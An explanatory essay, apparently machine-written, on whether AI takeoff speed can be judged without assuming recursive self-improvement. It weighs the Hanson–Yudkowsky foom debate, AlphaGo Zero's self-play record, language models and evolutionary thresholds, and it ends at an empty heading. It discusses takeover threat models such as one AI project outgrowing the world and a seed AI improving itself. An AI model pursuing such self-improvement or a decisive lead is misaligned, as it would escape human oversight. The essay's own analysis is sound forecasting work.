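# Can the speed of AI capability gains be judged without assuming recursive self-improvement?

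## The question, and what takeoff and recursive self-improvement mean

In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claimed in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that people can learn something about how fast AI will gain abilities without first assuming that AI improves itself. His claim is part of a long debate about AI takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Takeoff speed is how long that passage takes. A capability gain is an increase in what AI systems can do, as shown by a stated measure such as playing strength at a board game or a score on a set of mathematics problems. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the work of improving AI, so that each better system helps build the next.

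Many people who expect a fast takeoff expect it because of RSI. If observing RSI were the only way to judge the speed, nobody could do so until AI was already redesigning AI, and by then there might be little time left to act. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, points out that a fast takeoff may allow only one chance to get safety measures right. But the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in this argument, said in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, that people will know more about the problem later and that resources spent on it now have other uses. Waiting makes sense if useful evidence arrives while there is still time to act on it, so both positions depend partly on what people can learn before a takeoff.

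### Good's argument and the debate of 2008

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

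Good's argument doesn't specify how quickly machines improve. Every step applies whether a machine needs ten years or one night to design a slightly better successor. Good also didn't show that the improvements would stay the same size, since each new machine might improve on the last by less. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as the open problem and sketched three outcomes. In a "fizzle", improvements run out so quickly that AI never amounts to much. In a "combustion", AI takes over a growing share of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up gradually. In an "explosion", the first AI that can usefully reinvest its own intelligence does so quickly and leaves everyone else behind. Yudkowsky attributed the combustion view roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

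*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in late 2008. They called the explosion "foom", meaning a very fast takeoff in which one system or project outgrows the rest of the world.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools,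 and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a big community of builders and users. He saw no reason to expect a small team of AI minds to be an exception.

Hanson still expected change that was fast by ordinary standards. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper cites earlier work in which Hanson predicted a world economy that doubles in a month to a year. But he doubted that one project would produce that growth.

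Yudkowsky based his argument on the distinction between an optimising process (the meta level) and the things it makes (the object level). Natural selection produced cats, but they do not redesign it. Scientists build on earlier science, but with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. He argued that the optimiser has stayed almost unchanged throughout history while its products accumulated, and that an AI able to rewrite its own design would change the optimiser itself.

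Yudkowsky used a wheelbarrow as a rough analogy. A labourer who pushes it at constant speed $c$ has moved it a distance $x = ct$ after time $t$, which is a straight line on a graph. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, so that $dx/dt = kx$, the distance grows as $e^{kt}$. Yudkowsky called this folding the graph in on itself, and he expected an AI that puts much of its output back into its own improvement to stay flat below some threshold and go foom above it. The analogy alone doesn't establish this, because an exponential with a small $k$ can be very slow. Hanson objected more broadly that the division into levels was Yudkowsky's own untested theory, whereas economists had spent decades studying which innovations raise growth rates and which do not.

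Yudkowsky's case in 2008 relied heavily on self-improvement. He wrote that if the next great invention were only a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, the basic graphs would still hold, and he could well believe in an economy that doubled about every seven years. He thought that breaking the trend would take an AI that could rework the optimiser itself. He changed his argument in the 2017 MIRI post, writing that the debate could "start to settle for fast capability gains" before self-improvement began. His evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned the game of Go by playing against itself.

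### What counts as recursive self-improvement

A program that learns by self-play gets better at the game, but the learning procedure its engineers wrote doesn't change, so this is not RSI in the sense that mattered in 2008. The harder cases are those in which both AI and people contribute to AI research.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) "very inclusively". He counts everything from situations in which people still do almost all the work to those in which AI does all of it. He includes both an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds a new system from scratch, even if the gains soon peter out. This wide sense of RSI covers any AI help with improving AI. In the narrow sense, AI does the whole job, which is much closer to what Good had in mind.

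The question changes depending on which sense of RSI is meant. In the wide sense, RSI is already under way. Ord's examples include a 2016 project that used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, a 2022 project that used it to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, and the current use of AI to help write the code for new AI systems. Anyone who wants evidence free of RSI in this sense has to use data from years when AI's share of the work was negligible, or estimate that share and subtract it. In the narrow sense, leading AI companies describe RSI as a future step, in which they would hand the design of successors over to AI. Every measurement so far was then made without RSI, and Yudkowsky's claim becomes almost too easy to satisfy.

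The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* divides RSI differently. It calls RSI "easy" when AI systems replace human researchers and train new models, and "hard" when a system alters its own architecture while keeping its memories and goals. The distinction matters a good deal for whether the improved system keeps the old one's goals, but less for speed, since a chain of separate models can build on each improvement just as a single self-editing system can. One commenter replied that RSI is a continuum and cited the coding tool Claude Code as an early, partial case, because on some accounts it writes most of the code used to improve it. If RSI is a continuum, any date chosen for its start is a matter of judgement.

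### Rate, jump, date and lead

People often use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "foom" interchangeably, as CeSIA observes, which mixes up claims that need different evidence. One claim is about the rate of gain, meaning how much some measure of capability rises in a month or a year. Another is about a break in that rate, or discontinuity, which is a single advance well above the past trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that it equals. A third is about when takeoff begins, which is separate from its speed, because a takeoff that begins in 2060 could be faster than one that begins in 2030. A fourth is about whether one project pulls ahead of all the others.

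An invented example shows how the first two differ. Suppose takeoff means a thousandfold rise in some measure, which is about ten doublings. In one world, the measure doubles every three months without any jumps, so takeoff lasts 30 months. In another, it doubles every two years, except that one new system delivers two doublings at once. That is a discontinuity of four years' progress, but the remaining eight doublings still take 16 years, so takeoff is much slower than in the first world.

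This is why the word "gradual" can mislead. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the two camps, quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects "merely very powerful" AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor as the leading gradualist. But the essay on the two camps notes that continuous progress doesn't require a gap of years. A takeoff with a short gap would still be continuous if capability rose through it without sudden jumps.

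In the same example, a rival six months behind trails by a factor of four in the smooth, fast world, but by only about 19 per cent in the slow one, except around the jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggests that one party would arguably need a large discontinuity to gain a decisive strategic advantage, though a steep enough trend can also turn an ordinary head start into a wide gap. Ord expects RSI to do this to a rival who is a few months behind. Whether the gap lasts depends on how easily ideas leak. Hanson thought in 2008 that farming and industry had spread more evenly among competitors than earlier great innovations mainly because information had come to leak more easily, and he took this as a good sign for the future. Foom therefore requires both a very high rate of improvement and a lead that others cannot close, so evidence about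 the rate is not enough to establish it.

"Takeoff" is also ambiguous about whether the rapid progress produces the first highly capable AI system or follows it. Garfinkel (2020) coined a name for each possibility in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* describes the first as a jump that produces an extremely capable AI system when earlier systems were mostly inconsequential. Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* defines the second as extremely rapid improvement to superintelligence after the first highly capable system arrives, however that system came about. Either can happen without the other. General AI might arrive after decades of steady, visible progress and then improve rapidly, or it might appear abruptly and then improve slowly.

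Good argues for explosive progress after his machine exists, since it can't design anything before then. Takeoff, the passage from human ability to far beyond it, also belongs to this later period. Most of the evidence available without assuming RSI comes from the earlier period, when AI is still approaching human ability in one task or another. To estimate takeoff speed from that evidence, a forecaster must also assume that whatever set the pace below the human level will continue to set it above that level.

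### Two readings of "without assuming"

"Without assuming recursive self-improvement (RSI)" can mean using only data on human-driven progress, from a period when AI added little to AI research. Such data are largely free of RSI's effects, but they are getting old, and the wide sense of RSI makes the cut-off date disputable.

It can also be a restriction on the reasoning, which allows any data, including this year's, as long as nobody assumes that AI caused the gains. Suppose that the time a measure takes to double has fallen from eight months to four while researchers came to rely on AI for much of their coding. The later figure is inadmissible on the first reading, but on the second it is a valid measure of speed, and its cause (more computing power, bigger budgets, help from AI) is a separate question. In 2017 the two readings hardly differed, because AI was doing so little of the research.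 They now differ enough that a person can accept Yudkowsky's claim on one and reject it on the other.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains a warning that applies to both. It describes the first human-made, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started under the University of Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this because he understood the physics of the atoms, and he could not have learned it from a graph of the pile's earlier behaviour. Yudkowsky said he meant the pile as a simple illustration, not as an argument by analogy, but a record of past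 AI gains, however good, also cannot by itself rule out a change of pace once AI does the research.

If capability rises very fast while people do the research, a fast takeoff doesn't require a feedback loop, provided that the pace doesn't drop once AI passes the human level. Slow gains under human researchers would be much weaker evidence against a fast takeoff, because AI researchers might be quicker.

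## The argument from AlphaGo Zero, and Hanson's reply

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. The corresponding figures for chess are about 35 and 80. Before 2015, the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* that people had expected it to take at least another decade for a program to beat a professional.

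Their own program, AlphaGo, won such a match in October 2015. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, first trained AlphaGo to imitate human players. Its engineers trained a neural network, the policy network, on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it correctly predicted the human player's next move 57 per cent of the time. They then trained a copy of the network to win games against earlier versions of itself, and used those games to train another network, the value network, to predict the winner from a given position. During a match, a tree search explored possible continuations, using the policy network to select moves to consider and the value network, along with quick simulated games, to evaluate the resulting positions.

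### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented a much simpler program, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It had one network and started from random play. It learned without human games and ran no quick simulated games. For any position, the network gave a probability $p$ for each move and a number $v$ that estimated who would win.

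Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play, taking the move with the highest $Q + U$ at every step. $Q$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after that move, and $U$ is a bonus proportional to $p/(1+N)$, where $N$ is the number of times the search has already tried that move. The search therefore starts with moves to which the network gives high probability and shifts towards those that turn out well. Each move's final share of the visits gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, which is usually a better guide to strong moves than $p$.

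The program plays whole games against itself in this way and records the winner $z$ as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{T}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the next network better moves to copy. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, summed up this loop by saying that the program "becomes its own teacher". A new version had to win more than 55 per cent of 400 test games before it could replace the old one in generating training games.

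### The record from 2015 to 2017

DeepMind measured strength on the Elo scale. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the games between them, so a lead of 200 points means about three wins in four. The ratings below come from a tournament DeepMind ran between the versions at five seconds a move. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

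| Version | Best-known result | Elo | Chips used to play | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | Human games, then self-play |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | Human games, then self-play |
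| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | Self-play only |

Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs before AlphaGo, is rated roughly 1,900 on DeepMind's chart. AlphaGo Zero is rated 2,041 points above AlphaGo Fan, a gap at which the Elo formula predicts that the weaker side would win less than one game in 100,000.

Yudkowsky's post for MIRI opens by describing a program that uses four TPUs, becomes superhuman after three days and is the strongest AlphaGo yet. That description combines two training runs. In the three-day run, a smaller network played 4.9 million games, overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and then beat it 100–0. The strongest version used a network twice as deep and trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Four TPUs were enough to play a match, but not to train. Updating the network took 64 GPU workers, and generating the games took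 far more hardware than one machine. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 150 moves a game, 4.9 million games amount to about nine years of play, so to finish in three days, over a thousand games must have been running at once.

### What Yudkowsky took from it

As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson had doubted that a system's overall design (its "architecture") matters much compared with accumulated knowledge of each field and specialized components from many companies. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted against this, because it played better than its predecessors without the corner sequences and tactics that Go players had worked out over centuries. If the need for human knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains, it hadn't done so in Go.

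Yudkowsky also pointed out that a single laboratory, DeepMind, had done it. In Hanson's view, a single laboratory shouldn't get far ahead, because adapting AI to a new task takes parts made by many firms. DeepMind's program was too simple to need those parts. Yudkowsky supposed that if others couldn't copy it, they lacked either Google's chips or DeepMind's skill in using published ideas.

Yudkowsky also pointed to the speed of progress. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that DeepMind hardly bothered with human opponents. He attributed this to improving and simplifying the architecture, and took it to show that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". He admitted that AlphaGo is not a general AI. But he argued that if even a general AI is supposed to improve slowly, field by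 field, with help from a large market, then programs without that generality shouldn't improve like this.

In 2022 one of Yudkowsky's defenders listed what the 2008 case for a local foom had needed. The list does not depend on AI development being uneventful before self-improvement begins. It has these claims:

- Human brains are not hard to improve on.
- Fairly simple algorithms can do it, without a big library of components scattered across the economy.
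- Learning human culture faster or more accurately is not the only improvement that matters.
- General intelligence is not a bundle of narrow modules glued together.
- Whatever modules it does have work much better in one brain than spread among separate AIs.

AlphaGo Zero didn't need human knowledge of Go, which bears on the claims about brains and culture. Its design was simple and came from one laboratory, which bears on the claim about algorithms. The claims about modules get only a little support. When Silver and colleagues merged the policy and value networks into one, playing strength rose by about 600 Elo, which suggests that the two jobs helped each other, but both jobs were within Go. The two-year rise is direct evidence for Yudkowsky's separate point that gains can be fast while people are still doing the research, but it doesn't support any particular claim on the list.

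The argument about human knowledge is weaker than it looks, because AlphaGo Master used much the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but kept the human games and some hand-made features. Master was already 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero, which dropped the human material, was a further 327 points higher, though that comparison is imperfect. Most of the improvement on AlphaGo Lee therefore came while the program still used human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero does show that this knowledge was unnecessary. In the three-day run, it overtook a network of the same design trained on human games within 24 hours, although the human-trained network had been better at first.

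"Centuries of human learning in three days" also compares clock time, which favours the program. One commenter estimated that a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime, so the three-day run used more than a hundred lifetimes of play. The same commenter estimated that the program was about a million times more efficient than humanity as a whole, based on all the games people have played. Others objected that strong players learn mostly by analysing games and solving set problems, so the number of games is weak evidence either way.

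### Hanson's answer

Hanson replied within days. His question was how fast one AI system could gain ability relative to the rest of the world, across tasks about as broad as the world economy. He had never denied that an AI-based economy could grow faster than today's. Progress in single fields has often been quick, but he thought it had been slow when averaged over all fields. He had estimated that, at past rates, human-level AI might take centuries.

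Hanson classed AlphaGo Zero with the many simple, general tools from computer science that beat people at particular tasks, and he expected more of them. Computers sort lists better than anyone can, for example, and linear regression, which rests on general tools such as matrix inversion, makes predictions that no person could match. But he argued that people solve most problems by combining many tools in complicated ways, and that the hard part is usually managing the complexity. Architecture can matter a great deal in a small program, but in a large system it matters much less than the mass of detail, which is what he had meant in 2008.

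On this view, foom requires one last simple tool that, combined with those already known, is enough for nearly every task in the economy. Whoever found it could then overtake everyone else. Hanson didn't believe such a tool existed, though he conceded that neither side could easily prove the other wrong. He thought the discovery of one more tool was little evidence of whether a last one existed. Better evidence, in his view, was the complexity of systems that are already both strong and broad, arguably including the human brain.

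Some readers objected that AlphaGo Zero must be at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Hanson compared it to a big terrorist attack, which is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent, while each day without an attack is some evidence that they are becoming rarer. The whole record may leave the estimated frequency unchanged. He has a point about selective attention, since people write essays when a program beats the champion and rarely when nothing happens. But the comparison works only if Hanson already expected breakthroughs this large about as often as they occur.

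Yudkowsky hadn't predicted it either. He wrote that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains. The result could still be evidence for his view. If it had a 10 per cent chance under his view and a 5 per cent chance under Hanson's, it would double the odds in favour of his. But neither of them gave a figure beforehand, so we don't know how large the shift should be.

By 2019 Hanson was willing to call AlphaGo "a lump". He told AI Impacts that it fit the unevenness of computer innovation over the previous 70 years, though not a picture in which every team always makes equal progress. He also said he would change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a whole system's performance. Researchers could look for them by varying the architecture and the effort separately. An architecture that improved performance by 10 per cent would be worth having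 but would hardly affect how AI arrives, whereas one that improved it by a factor of 10 or 100 could put its discoverer far ahead of everyone else.

DeepMind had already run a small study of this kind. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games, using either older layers or newer residual layers, and either separate or combined networks. Residual layers added over 600 Elo, and combining the networks added about 600 more. A lead of 600 points means winning about 97 per cent of games, so architecture mattered a great deal in Go. Hanson could fairly answer that he had conceded this for simple tools, and that nobody knows how to translate Elo points into a factor of economic usefulness. He could add that DeepMind took residual layers from published research on image recognition, and that borrowing good components from the wider research community is roughly how he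 said progress works.

DeepMind's ideas spread quickly too. On 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind's announcement, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source program based on the AlphaGo Zero paper. The code doesn't play well without a trained network, so a laboratory with enough hardware to train one could still keep a lead for a while. But a laboratory would struggle to keep the permanent lead that foom requires once its method was published.

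### Whether self-play is self-improvement

If self-play counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI), Yudkowsky's best example includes the process he wanted to leave out of his argument. The training loop resembles RSI, since each version produces the games that make the next one stronger, and one can argue that it qualifies in the wide sense of the term. A small part of the design was also automated. DeepMind used an optimisation program to choose settings for the tree search, and re-optimised them for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run.

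Still, people chose the layers, the search formula, the quantity to minimise and the test for accepting a new version, and all of these stayed fixed throughout training. In Yudkowsky's 2008 terms, training improved the object level but not the meta level.

The results don't look like a runaway either. The 40-day run passed AlphaGo Lee in about three days and reached AlphaGo Master's level in about three weeks, but the last 19 days added only about 300 Elo points. A steady rise in Elo would mean that the odds of winning against a fixed opponent multiplied by the same factor each day, and AlphaGo Zero's rise slowed over time. Part of the reason may be that perfect play limits how strong a Go player can get. Whatever the cause, progress can slow even when a system improves its own training data.

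The three days of training measure how fast a fixed program learns, given enough chips, while the two years of research measure how fast DeepMind's researchers found better programs. The two years count as human-driven progress because people made every design change, and self-play was only a training method they used. The objection therefore seriously weakens Yudkowsky's claim about takeoff speed if the claim is based on the three days, but not if it is based on the two years.

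### Whether a jump in Go was cheap

The two years partly reflect how little anyone had spent on Go before. Zen, a leading commercial program, was the work of one Japanese programmer, Yoji Ojima. The first AlphaGo paper has 20 authors, and the program that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Others report Christiano's general point that Go was not a competitive industry, and that competitive industries see smaller jumps because someone has usually taken the easy gains already. The companies now building general AI compete fiercely, so this argument would predict smaller jumps there.

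Just before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage discussed its win over Fan Hui in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. He quoted the president of the British Go Association, who called the win a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage allowed that it might have come a few years ahead of the previous trend. But small teams with little data and hardware had produced that trend, and he thought anyone could have foreseen faster gains once a big laboratory joined in. Hanson recalled in 2019 that someone had found the result off trend when plotted against time but on trend when plotted against computing power.

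More money and hardware explain AlphaGo Fan well. They explain the later versions less well, because DeepMind was already in the field by then and the hardware needed to play was shrinking. In Silver and Hassabis's chart, AlphaGo Fan's chips had a rated power draw of over 40,000 watts and AlphaGo Lee's about 10,000, while the four-TPU versions needed only a small fraction of that. The chart doesn't cover training, so a bigger training budget may still explain part of the gain. Some easy improvements may also have remained, since two years is a short time to exhaust a field that one person could previously lead.

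Go programs had also been improving before DeepMind's. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968 and the defeat of Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, to May 2017, 49 years later. Around 2000 a professional could give a program a head start of ten stones and still win. In 2012 the program Zen needed a head start of only four to beat the top-grade professional Takemiya Masaki. So programs had been closing in on professionals for over a decade, and Yudkowsky's two years begin just as they caught up. The new development after 2015 was how quickly they went from the professional level to far beyond it. That part of the record also most resembles a takeoff, because it begins at human ability.

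Competition may also protect less against sudden jumps than Christiano's argument suggests. One reply is that the industry may be competing over a shallow kind of intelligence that sells well at every stage, while a deeper kind earns little until it is nearly complete. Few firms would then pursue the deeper kind, even if AI as a whole were heavily funded, and a jump as big as AlphaGo's could happen despite the competition. Nobody has shown that AI divides up in this way.

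### What one closed game can show

Go suits self-play unusually well. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has played games professionally, noted in a comment on the forum copy of the post that Go has no hidden information and no luck. It is always clear who won, and the position on the board is nearly all a player needs to know. A computer can also simulate the game perfectly. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, a scoring method and the board's symmetries built in, so it could test any line of play quickly and easily. People can't run millions of perfect trials overnight to learn how a drug behaves in the body or whether a business will succeed.

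Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, suggesting that Hanson's side might now say the world is full of hard-to-learn facts that people needed centuries to gather. If so, he wrote, they should state that assumption and watch for signs that it was false, since people who had all the facts of Go still needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in days. His reply has some force where the main limit on progress is thinking. But as another commenter put it, most of what anyone knows about China comes from other people, and self-play can't supply it.

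Mowshowitz expected the method to work on chess with hardly any changes. Another commenter doubted it, because chess rewards fast calculation, and guessed that the best chess program might use no neural network at all. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (December 2017) presented DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used the same method, trained afresh for each game. It beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, and a leading program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The doubter called the work impressive but estimated that AlphaZero's chips had about 5,000 times the processing power of Stockfish's, perhaps enough to explain the win without any gain from the neural network. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learned the same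 games, as well as Atari video games, without knowing the rules in advance.

The method therefore worked for more than one game. But it was extended only to other games with a clear score and unlimited, easily generated practice, and AlphaZero needed a new network for each of its three games. Hanson's question was about a single system that could do well across the economy, and none of these programs was close to being one.

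### From Go to language models

GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI language models that learn by predicting the next word of a text, later provided evidence on that question. In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's post and commented on the discussion forum LessWrong that much of its argument also fitted these models. They used the transformer, a simple standard design, with a lot of computing power, and they beat many specialised programs without extra training for the task. GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 mainly because it was bigger. Kokotajlo was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead, since specialised systems still beat GPT-3 on many tasks. A year later he judged that GPT-3's lead had been about a year or two.

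Both AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 support the claim that a simple algorithm can achieve a lot, but AlphaGo Zero discarded human knowledge, whereas GPT-3 learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. The language models learned mostly from the accumulated culture Hanson describes, which was not an obstacle to them.

In 2021 Yudkowsky said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needs before it begins to generalise, and by how fast such systems improve with more computing power. He could now imagine scaling alone taking AI to human level or somewhat beyond. Fast gains could then come well before any foom, and the world might spend a while with AI that is very capable but not superintelligent. Fast progress under human researchers is therefore weaker support for his case for foom than it seemed in 2017, because it may only bring AI to the point where a foom could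 start.

Hanson's reply has held up worst on breadth of ability. By 2026 one general model can write software, translate between languages, work through mathematics and answer questions about medicine or law, without a separate program for each. In 2017 a reader who leaned towards Hanson had said that he would move towards Yudkowsky if AI systems kept becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Whether that has happened depends on how complexity is measured, because the core code of a language model is still short, but what the model has learned makes it vastly more complex than any program of 2017. In 2019 Hanson compared the brain to a program of 100,000 lines in which 100 lines account for most of what it does, and he doubted that any easy learning algorithm would find the rest. General models have learned the equivalent of a great many of those lines from text, which seriously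 weakens his view that people would have to assemble broad ability piece by piece.

An AI's ability to handle what text leaves out is harder to judge. Hanson suggested, as a test, an artificial insect that could survive in a complicated simulated world, with predators, parasites and a colony to run. Hardly any of the detail needed for this is in books. He had also asked in 2017 whether one system could outgrow everyone else, and a model can be very broad without doing that. GPT-3 gave OpenAI a lead of a year or two, but OpenAI didn't outgrow the rest of the economy, and its competitors caught up.

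## The argument from human evolution and other thresholds

People improved Go programs and language models by redesigning them or making them bigger, but Yudkowsky's other main example of fast gains, human evolution, had no designer. Over about five million years, natural selection turned ape-like ancestors into humans, whose brains are around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Farming, writing, science and spaceflight all came in roughly the last 12,000 years, about a quarter of one per cent of that time, while the brain changed very little. Natural selection never redesigned itself and people couldn't redesign their brains, so these gains did not depend on recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the sense that mattered in 2008.

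### Five million years of bigger brains

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of the argument in his 2013 paper. He claimed that brains had not become harder to improve as they got better. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative that walked upright, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had taken ten times as long as the one before, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. Yudkowsky conceded that three named fossils prove little, since nobody knows how much mental progress occurred in each interval. He relied instead on the general record of brain sizes, tools and campfires, which he thought looked like a straight line or a slightly accelerating curve.

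His argument from energy is more careful. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 per cent. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour using the saved energy elsewhere, and the brain would shrink. Instead, brains grew as they became more efficient, which suggests that the benefits of extra thinking continued to outweigh the energy it used. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do now, so this may have stopped recently.

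One objection is that selection for intelligence became much stronger over time and so hid the growing difficulty. Yudkowsky agreed that it probably had become stronger, but used a result from population genetics to argue that this could hide only so much. If a mutation raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction $s$, it has about a $2s$ chance of spreading through the whole population, and it needs about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations to do so, where $N$ is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. One with an advantage a hundred times smaller has a 0.06 per cent chance and needs about 87,500 generations. Mutations that help very little therefore hardly ever spread, so the ones that built the human brain must each have raised fitness appreciably. Their effect on intelligence could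 still have been small because, as Yudkowsky noted, if everyone prefers the cleverest mate, a tiny mental advantage can bring a large reproductive one.

To apply any of this to AI, he had to compare natural selection with engineering. Engineers, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead, so he expected them to find every step easier. If they needed 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they then needed another 90 to reach the human level. But he acknowledged that engineers might find the early steps vastly easier than evolution did and the later ones only slightly easier, in which case we could infer little about their progress from a steady evolutionary record. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study it.

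Even if Yudkowsky read the fossils correctly, they show a steady process with steady results. A fourfold increase in five million years is two doublings. He reached foom by asking what would happen if the mind being improved also did the improving, which is RSI. The fossil record is therefore evidence mainly against a "fizzle", in which improvements soon run out. The case for fast gains without RSI has to rest on how much more humans can do than chimpanzees after a fairly small change in the brain.

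### Soares's thresholds

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, bases his own expectation on that contrast. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger (2022) argued that MIRI had talked so much about RSI because it was answering people who thought AI could never get far beyond human ability, or that growth would carry on as usual. They considered it more important that a smart enough AI would far surpass people. They now thought that people might "fumble their way" to an AI with extreme abilities before it did much to improve itself. For example, a large, tangled system might work out how to build nanotechnology before it understood how it worked itself.

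In the discussion that followed, Soares said that his expectation of a sharp rise did not particularly depend on RSI. He said that natural selection had pushed humans past some threshold, after which a process that was neither natural selection nor RSI produced many further gains. He expected more shocks like that. An AI might reach the threshold that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't, the one for RSI, or one that nobody has foreseen, and whichever came first could start the rise. He still guessed that some self-modification would play a part, and he conceded that he and Yudkowsky had perhaps conflated the RSI threshold with the others.

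Critics asked why anyone should expect thresholds. Soares's side answered that scientific understanding often comes suddenly, and that inventing a new field is a discrete step that makes other discoveries possible. Their main reason, though, was that humans never evolved separate brain parts for astrophysics, biochemistry and economics. One kind of brain was enough for all of them, and the fields arose within a few centuries of one another. On this view, an AI that can really do one science will have what it needs for the rest, so it could cross many thresholds at about the same time.

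The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Homo sapiens* is around 300,000 years old and did none of these sciences for nearly all of that time. If the sciences appeared together, the likely trigger is something that changed in recent centuries, such as printing or scientific societies. The shared brain explains why people can do every science, but not why they started when they did. Soares could answer that an AI wouldn't have to wait, since the libraries and laboratories already exist. That is a fair point about AI, but it implies that culture was a large part of why humans developed the sciences.

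One reader objected to the history in the post by Soares and Bensinger, saying that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was once called, had intended to build a "seed AI", a program that would take over the work of improving itself. The reader cited the institute's website from about 2006 and a 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky jokingly renamed it the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". RSI was therefore central to the institute's own plans as well as a way of answering sceptics. Soares and Bensinger partly concede this, writing that a seed AI was Yudkowsky's top guess before the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The objection doesn't refute the argument from thresholds, but it shows that MIRI kept its conclusion after the route it had favoured came to look less likely. That is a reason to want evidence for thresholds that doesn't depend on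 MIRI's judgement.

### Culture, and what evolution selected for

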